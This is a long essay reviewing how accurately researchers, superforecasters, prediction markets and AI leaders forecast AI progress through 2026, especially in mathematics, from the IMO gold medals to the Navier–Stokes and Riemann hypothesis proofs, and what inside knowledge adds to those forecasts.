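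Other results from late 2026 suggest that benchmark forecasts do not apply directly to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on tasks that researchers gave to AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, while work inside a company often depends on unstated knowledge. The gap is therefore a problem for anyone who uses METR's trend to predict automation, but it does not make the trend wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

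### Who came closest, and two common errors

Todd compared forecasts made by different groups over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well. Almost everyone underestimated AI in mathematics. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by then.

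The ranking does not hold on every question. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast than experts for the time horizon at the end of 2026, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Applying Todd's rule about company leaders also does not make Musk's claim correct.

For three of the panel forecasts Todd reviewed, the result fell within his interval, and two others were much too low. He attributes his errors partly to often choosing a figure halfway between two trends. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older rate, and it continued at the faster rate.

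If the 50% horizon starts at five hours in late November 2025 and follows the older trend of doubling every 210 days, it reaches about 19 hours at the end of 2026. On the recent trend of doubling every 135 days, it reaches about 39 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, a little above the older trend. A median between the two trends is reasonable when a forecaster is unsure which will hold, but the range then needs to include both outcomes comfortably. Cotra's 80th percentile was about 40 hours, which left only a one in five chance of growth faster than the recent trend.

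Todd's second error was to treat equal point gains on a benchmark as equal progress. He later came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than 10% to 12%. This works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double. A common way to account for the 100% maximum is to assume that each equal step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. The table applies the step from 2% to 4% to higher scores on this basis.

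| Starting score | Adding 2 points | Doubling | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% | Impossible | 89% |

A forecaster who adds points will therefore underestimate progress most when a benchmark is new and scores are just starting to rise, as with LiveCodeBench Pro. But the odds method can overestimate progress, because real scores do not always follow the curve to the top. Some of the AI Digest forecasters used similar reasoning for SWE-bench Verified and predicted scores near 90%, about nine points above the result. Todd says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

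## 2021 to 2026: from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts found that almost everyone underestimated AI in mathematics. The mathematics forecasts run from 2021, when no AI could win a medal in a school contest, to days before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### A bet on olympiad gold

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. Christiano expected gradual improvement, because before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky answered that a slightly worse human, *Homo erectus*, also came before modern humans. He thought people could always find earlier systems that foreshadowed a breakthrough, but that this was easy only in hindsight.

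Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event to which they gave clearly different probabilities, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

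Christiano raised his initial estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, because four problems out of six are sometimes enough for gold, some problems are nearly mechanical, and AI would have four years to get lucky. He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem of each contest, and gave it only a 4% chance of solving one in any of the four years. Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate.

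Christiano also worked out in advance how much the result should change people's trust in each of them. The calculation compares the probabilities that the two gave to whatever happens:

If an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after four years without one. Christiano accepted that people might reasonably adjust by less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. He said that a gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

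In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the company's model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and written its proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind's model scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Days earlier, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had noted that no AI had yet reached gold.

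People then argued about the terms of the bet, as they had over the MATH benchmark. Early in the conversation both men had spoken of a deadline at the end of 2025, but *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, records Christiano's view that the AI had to exist before the contest. The results clearly met the looser condition, and probably the stricter one too, since the models had attempted the 2025 problems under contest rules.

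Yudkowsky therefore won, with a log score of −1.83 to Christiano's −2.53. But both had thought a gold unlikely, as had the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Users of the play-money market were closer. One reported betting the probability of a gold down from 58% to 40%, and thought the bet was good value.

Christiano's other forecast held up. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed problem 6, the hardest of the 2025 contest. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest, but it took longer than the contest allows, and under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3. The gold also followed a silver-medal score by DeepMind in 2024, which fits Christiano's view that progress would be gradual, though he badly underestimated its speed.

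In the discussion of the bet, a former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought that specialised programs for geometry, equations and so on could together win gold, and might score 35 points on the 2015 problems. Ten contests later, DeepMind's model got exactly that score. The medallist was right that gold was within reach, but DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it with general language models, without needing specialised programs.

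### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and mostly unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each problem has a known answer that a computer can check. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years.

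The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was also cautious. Only 23% of its experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, 22 months after the benchmark's release.

Much of the error again comes from adding points instead of multiplying the odds. Between November 2024 and December 2025 the score rose by about 3 points a month, to 40%. Anyone who extended that straight line would have expected about 66% by September 2026. Over the same 13 months, the odds of a correct answer grew about 33-fold, from 0.02 to 0.67. Continuing at that rate for nine more months gives 88%, much closer to the actual 94%. Forecasters can use this method without any knowledge of mathematics or of how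 the models work, but here it relies on only two scores.

Forecasts over a single year were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judged that the AI Digest survey's 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was about right. Epoch AI also points out that people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly may still think human-level AI is far off, if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it.

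### Forecasts about unsolved problems

FrontierMath problems have known answers, so they do not test whether a model can find new results. The best-known test of that is the Millennium Prize, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000 offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

In December 2024 AI Impacts again surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, and more than 1,000 replied. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had found a median of 27 years for long-standing unsolved problems, or about 2050. The median date was therefore about four years later than in the survey 14 months before, and OpenAI had released the first reasoning model between the two. This fits Scott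 Alexander's suggestion that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked.

In August and September 2025, just after the olympiad results, the expert panel's survey asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The respondents included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), but the experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the most confident quarter and 30% for the least confident quarter.

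Forecasts on public sites were similar. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, another prediction market, stood at 31% in July 2025. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025, and 73 forecasters correctly put the chance at only 1%.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for AI and a Millennium problem |
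|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Prediction market | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 |
| Panel's experts | August to September 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | August to September 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |

One group of forecasters became more pessimistic as the models improved. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025. It moved to August 2035 by August 2025, a month after the olympiad golds, and to December 2035 by June 2026. The drift may mean little, because fewer than 20 people had answered and some may not have updated their forecasts. But the group did not foresee what happened soon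 after.

A few people expected much faster progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy". Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus had also called it misleading for an OpenAI employee to suggest that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis.

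### From exercises to new results

In spring 2026 there was still good evidence for the cautious view. Epoch AI had added a set of unsolved research problems to FrontierMath, and on 1 May its index listed at most one of them as solved by AI, according to Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In *A historic day for mathematics*, Romik (2026) calls this the first time AI has made a breakthrough on an important and well-known research problem.

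AI systems did less well on research questions that the companies had not chosen. In the second round of First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, the best system answered six or seven of ten problems essentially correctly. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that this system was built around OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and could consult other companies' models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. The models were good at finding obscure references and doing calculations that people had found too tedious, but they also produced a lot of worthless text. Graders had to separate good proofs from bad ones by hand, and some wrong answers cost nearly $1,000.

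OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. A reader of the earlier results could have expected AI to become a useful but expensive assistant.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can become infinite for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

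The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), says OpenAI first set groups of agents to work on all the remaining Millennium problems. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about an idealised fluid in about 50 hours, the company moved all the agents to Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and Sam Altman put the cost at around $10 million. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

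Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already solved part of the problem in almost the same way as the agents. They built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster publicly questioned how OpenAI had come to its method. The pace of the pair's work is more useful to a forecaster, because they made slow progress for most of a year and then rapid progress from mid-August, with newer models.

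Hassabis's remark pointed to the middle of 2026, so he was only a few months early, although another company was first. Later press reports suggested that he was thinking of Navier–Stokes. His accuracy is hard to credit to a general method because he could see work inside DeepMind that outsiders could not. Aidan McLau, who had given a 60% chance of a Millennium problem being solved in 2025, was less than a year early.

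### Dan Mayland and the two-year rule

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also helps run the panel, gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland began with the wording. "Substantially assist" meant that five specialists would agree AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. "Solved" meant that the Clay Institute had said so. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a proof would have to appear before the end of 2025, only months away. Mayland was pleased to find this detail, which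 would help his Brier score and let him put the probability "almost to zero" without deciding how good AI would be at mathematics.

For the later dates he had to judge AI itself. History suggested slow progress, since the problems were on average about a century old and only one had been solved since the prize began. He thought FrontierMath scores might be relevant, but he did not know how well they predicted performance on problems that need deep thought over long periods. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast most, so he put much of his effort into deciding whether to believe it. He also considered why his forecast might turn out to be wrong. He might have overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine, since a task that is extremely hard for people may not be hard for AI, or he might have believed too much of the hype. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress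 than overestimated it, because DeepMind was already using AI and the technology was not going to get worse.

The 2% forecast will almost certainly score very well. OpenAI published its proof in September 2026, so the two years end in September 2028 at the earliest. Todd gave 7% for the same date, but his reason was that he doubted AI's ability. The table gives each forecast two scores, one under the prize rules, assuming the institute recognises nothing by the end of 2027, and one based on whether AI had found a proof.

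| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score under the prize rules | Brier score for finding a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |

Mayland's forecast is the better of the two in the first column and the worse in the second. Judging him by the second column is unfair, because he never meant to estimate what AI could do. But a reader who saw only "2% by 2027" in a summary of the panel's results would have concluded that AI was very unlikely to solve a Millennium problem within two years, when in fact it solved one in a year.

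His 40% for 2030 contains more information about AI than it seems to. Because of the two-year wait, the proof would have to appear by the end of 2028:

P(counts by 2030) = P(published by end of 2028) × P(accepted by end of 2030, if published by then)

Neither factor can be more than 1, so a consistent forecaster who says 40% must give publication by the end of 2028 at least a 40% chance. If the chance of acceptance in time is 80%, the implied chance of publication is 50%. On this reading, Mayland was far more optimistic about AI than the typical panel member.

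The panel's median of about 20% is harder to interpret because the forecasters may not all have been answering the same question. A forecaster who knew the rule and answered 20% meant at least a 20% chance of a published proof by 2028, while one who didn't know it probably meant a 20% chance by 2030. Mayland suspected that the fine print had lowered the forecasts, and warned that a poorly defined question can "get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

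The same rules could distort the result of the 2030 question in the opposite direction. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes as long with Navier–Stokes, the question will resolve as "no", and the people who gave AI the lowest chance will score best.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A formula called the zeta function equals zero for infinitely many inputs, and the hypothesis is that all of these, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency.

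In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and then made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was impressed, but said that even an optimist would see "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. Howlett wrote in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

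On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, each solving an open problem. Alpöge started from one of them, which he and Claude combined with other ideas. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day the organisations behind Lean had confirmed it with several independent checking programs. They also checked that the statement proved in the code is the real hypothesis and that the proof does not exploit a loophole in the software (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

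Maynard's statement may still be correct, because he was talking about particular approaches and the eventual proof used a different one. It developed from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. But knowing that one approach won't work is little help in predicting how soon someone will find another that does, especially when AI can try hundreds.

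Forecasters who had considered all routes did no better:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | 10% for any further Millennium problem by the end of the year |
| Metaculus | Days before the proof | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2035 |

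The superforecasters' figure comes from Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It was a poor forecast but by far the best in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the Metaculus dates look worse than they should because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. He still thinks nobody's current estimate was close to 2026.

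A forecast given as a date can also hide how surprised the forecaster should be. If the chance of a proof is the same every day and the median is nine years away, the chance in any 40-day period is about 0.8%. When a user asked Claude about a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its log score was −7.6, against −4.8 for the 0.8% implied by Metaculus. Its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence, since someone who asks about such an unlikely event may have heard that it has already happened.

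Some of the questions remain open. Alpöge chose the setting in which to look for a proof, so the result may not count for a question about AI "operating independently", though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The Clay Institute called the result historic but has not awarded the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that mathematicians must first understand the proof and broadly accept it.

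Forecasters may since have begun to overestimate progress. Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

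### Who expected new results

Todd gave two reasons for his 7%. He had not expected models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. The gap existed, since models had made only slight progress on Epoch AI's unsolved problems by May 2026, but it lasted only months. AI solved hundreds of open problems in the same year that scores on FrontierMath reached 94%.

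Tao gave a more specific reason for caution in March 2026, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's account supports the second possibility, since he describes joining two quite different ideas and drawing on an enormous range of existing mathematics. Tao seems to have correctly predicted what the proof would require but overestimated how long it would take to find. A model trained on most of the literature that can test hundreds of combinations is well suited to looking for connections, and the time people take to find them is a poor guide to how long the model will need.

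Scott Alexander, who was not a mathematician and did not build language models, made the earliest argument that they would get this far, in a February 2019 post that Häggström quotes. He predicted that GPT-2 would fail to add four thousand and eight to two thousand and six, but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn the pattern in such sums and succeed. He then asked what would happen if someone gave a program of this kind almost unlimited resources and the opening words of a proof about P versus NP. He based the argument on what GPT-2 had already learned without being taught, such as counting to five. The prediction about addition came true with GPT-3 the following year. The part about proofs had no date, and assuming "almost unlimited" resources made it nearly impossible to refute, so it deserves more credit as an explanation of why predicting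 text might lead to mathematics than as a forecast.

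## Do people who know how the models work forecast them better?

Individual cases can't show whether inside knowledge helps people forecast language models. Scott Alexander, who had never built one, foresaw in 2019 that a language model could learn to add, while Yann LeCun was wrong about what neural networks could learn from text, though he helped invent their modern form. Part of the difficulty is that "inside knowledge" can mean at least four different things.

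### Four kinds of inside knowledge

The first is theory, which means knowing what calculations a transformer can perform and what its training rewards. Most of this is public, so anyone willing to read the papers can learn it.

People who use models a lot learn which failures go away when they reword the prompt, even if they don't know any theory. Unlike Hofstadter, the blogger who retested his nonsense questions knew to try a different instruction.

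Some people also know unpublished results. One participant in the forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months early. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, one reader argued that contests should welcome such information because it makes forecasts more accurate. Another replied that people who have promised to keep a secret are not allowed to bet on it. If insiders stay out, an expert group's score excludes its best-informed members on the questions where they had an advantage, but if they take part, the score partly reflects results they had already seen rather than skill at forecasting.

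Finally, people inside a laboratory know which problems it is working on and what it intends to release. Outsiders get some of this from interviews. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on the second survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Members who thought AI would probably help solve a Millennium Prize problem cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that a solution was close, so their forecasts depended partly on whether they believed him.

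Most comparisons between groups don't separate understanding of how the models work from experience using them or knowledge of recent results. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but that could be because they understood the models better, used them more or had heard about Google's Minerva before making their forecasts. Benjamin Todd's finding that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did doesn't separate these explanations either.

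### Four professions, one forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is large enough to compare professions. Its second survey had 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on the questions from the first three surveys where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

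The institute concluded that the professions expect much the same future. The extra dozen could reflect a few real differences, but the same people answered many of the questions, so one unusual group of respondents could explain several of the dozen. Either way, the panel's answers give little support to the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic.

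The panel provides much less evidence about inside knowledge. Tetlock and Karger describe its members as prominent people of the kind that policymakers consult. Choosing people this way is sensible for finding out what influential experts think, but it doesn't sort them by what they know. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. If those 20 had unusual information, the median for the whole industry group might not reflect it.

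Groups that agree can also all be wrong in the same way, because people in different professions read the same news and extend the same trends. For example, experts, superforecasters and the public gave nearly the same forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026, and a model had reached or nearly reached the forecast value by May.

The institute plans to score subgroups of experts as its questions resolve, but no ranking by profession seems to have appeared yet. The closest evidence comes from METR's trial with programmers, where economists and machine-learning experts overestimated AI's help by about the same amount. The programmers also overestimated it, but by less, perhaps because they knew the work.

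One weak sign favours the experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved because the superforecasters moved further, as one would expect if the experts had been closer to the truth to begin with, but the ratings can't be checked against the outcome until 2040.

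### Choosing between research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues tested expert judgement more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed experts pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The descriptions left out the results.

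Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language technology, about two-thirds of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs of ideas, taking about nine minutes per pair. The researchers competed against a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

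| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no better than tossing a coin. The 60% in the second row isn't evidence that they did better, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. With about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people tossing coins would get about 69% right on average.

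The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each sided with the group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But five people answering by coin toss would each side with their group's majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it.

Forty-five pairs are too few to prove that experts have no skill at this. Their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, and the system's lead of seven pairs could be luck. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it had learned something, but no experts attempted that set. The system also got 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects right, but that sample is too small to rule out luck.

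The scoring was stricter for the models than for the people. Wen and colleagues asked each model every question twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted the question as correct only if the model was right both times. A model guessing at random would score 25% under this rule. Wen and colleagues describe ordinary models as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before the extra training, so it may have been better at forecasting than that description suggests.

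Training GPT-4.1 only on which idea had won raised its accuracy to 77%, while training it to write out its reasons first left it at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect the reasons were poor, because GPT-4.1 wrote them itself and was bad at the task. Still, the best forecaster in the study learned from past results without anyone giving it a theory of why some ideas work.

Nobody knows what the system learned. Wen and colleagues checked whether it simply preferred newer ideas, longer descriptions or ideas from famous laboratories, and found at most a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They call the system a black box and say it could still depend on misleading features. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for much smaller models, to choose which ideas are worth testing.

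Picking the better of two methods is also a narrower task than forecasting what models will be able to do. A researcher who is bad at picking methods could still judge correctly that some method will soon succeed, because many people are trying different ones. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, misjudged several of the individual improvements to Minerva but got the total nearly right.

### A quiz about GPT-4

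Hands-on knowledge should help most with a model that already exists. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asks players to estimate the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answers each of 28 questions correctly. The questions range from the capital of France to chess moves, crossword clues and drawings. Carlini suspected that most people who speak confidently about what language models can't do are unaware of what current models can do.

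The quiz uses the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69. Carlini publishes the players' average score for each question, and the mean over all 28 is 1.40, about what someone would get by giving the actual outcome a 25% chance every time. The players' average beat 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and a calculus problem.

Most players may still have done at least as well as a coin flip. The largest penalty on the results pages is 6.9, for giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.1%. If one answer in five received that penalty and the other four were perfect, the average would still be about 1.38. The figures therefore show that overconfidence worsened scores, but not how many people were overconfident.

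Carlini also invites players to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, so the quiz is probably harder than a random sample of tasks. The published averages don't separate AI researchers from other players, so we can't tell from them whether experience helped. But the players probably know more about GPT-4 than most people, since they chose to play a game about it on a machine-learning researcher's website, and as a group they still did badly. If people are this unsure about a model they can try, there is little reason to trust a critic's list of things the next one will fail at.

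### What a theory adds to a trend

A trend line doesn't show where the trend will stop. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, some people forecast scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, that were higher than the test allows. Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at about 1.82, averaged over the seven problems, and suspects that these forecasters never considered it. That limit is a fact about the test, but knowledge of the models can reveal limits too. Theorems about transformers gave good reason to think that models answering without written steps would stall on long problems, and such models were still doing badly on the original ARC puzzles in 2026.

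Theory can also help predict where models will fail, as *Embers of Autoregression* did for rare tasks and improbable answers. It can also identify changes in method that matter. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not, which past scores would not have revealed.

These successful forecasts all depend on developers continuing to build, train or use a model in a certain way. Forecasting what models will do in two years also requires forecasting what their developers will do, and knowing the mathematics of attention helps little with that.

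The best argument for extrapolation is that most of the failed mechanism-based predictions identified a real obstacle but assumed that the method would stay fixed. LeCun did not allow for models that learn to repair their mistakes, and Dziri and colleagues did not allow for better ways of training models on long calculations. Extrapolating from measured performance avoids this mistake because the trend already includes the effects of earlier changes in method, and it requires no theory of how the skill works.

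The weakness of extrapolation is that forecasters have to choose which trend to extend, as Todd did in early 2025. Epoch AI read people's explanations for their RE-Bench forecasts and found that those who extended past progress arrived at different numbers, often without saying which data they had used. A new benchmark may have no trend to extend.

### Who saw reasoning models coming

Reasoning models are a good test of both approaches because they changed how developers train models and how people use them. Several people had expected something similar before OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

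| Who | When | What they expected | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | Models would write notes to themselves, and by 2025 running them for longer would matter more than size | Trend in model size, and thinking about how people would use the models |
| Jacob Steinhardt | July 2022 | Better chain of thought would add 3 to 5 points on MATH, possibly 10 | Technical reading and discussion |
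| Jacob Steinhardt | 2023 | Companies might routinely train models on successful chains of thought | A method OpenAI had published |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | October 2023 | Longer chains of thought would make new kinds of problem solvable | Mathematical proof |
| Friends of Dwarkesh Patel | June 2024 | Developers would reward reasoning that led to correct answers, within a couple of years | Unclear |

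Of the forecasts with a clear technical basis, Steinhardt's second came closest to what happened. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he warned that companies might start routinely training models on the models' own successful solutions without telling anyone. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning instead of simply imitating good solutions, but both methods strengthen reasoning that works.

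The underlying idea was public by 2022, when researchers published STaR, a method in which a model learns from its own successful chains of thought. Outsiders couldn't know how well it would work with far more computing power, while people at OpenAI could see unpublished results. Seeing those results helped more with predicting the timing than understanding the theory did. François Chollet understood the technique and still misjudged how close it was to working.

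Apart from Steinhardt's estimate for MATH, none of the forecasts in the table said how large the improvement would be.

Trend lines drawn in mid-2024 would have given forecasts for December 2024 that were far too low on the original ARC puzzles. Language models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and extending that line gives about 6% for December. The best program of any kind had gone from about 20% to 35% over the same period, which gives about 37%. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power.

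Extrapolation does much better on time horizons than on ARC. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days, the length of task that models could do would have grown about fivefold between July 2024 and late November 2025. At the faster doubling rates for 2024 and 2025, it actually grew about elevenfold. The trend line would have been too low by a factor of two, which is still a serious error. This reconstruction makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it would have been, because METR had not yet published its time horizons in mid-2024 and the long-run rate includes some later models.

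The difference probably comes from how much history each trend line covers. Time horizons had been growing for years, through several changes in how developers trained models, so extending the trend partly accounted for another such change. Language models had barely started to score on ARC, and a line through two points near zero gave no basis for predicting what would happen when a new method began to work.

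A theory could easily have made a forecaster do worse. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that people were debating at the end of 2024 whether scaling was hitting a wall. Someone who thought that larger pretrained models were bringing smaller gains, and that pretraining was the only way to improve models, would have predicted a slowdown just as reasoning models took over.

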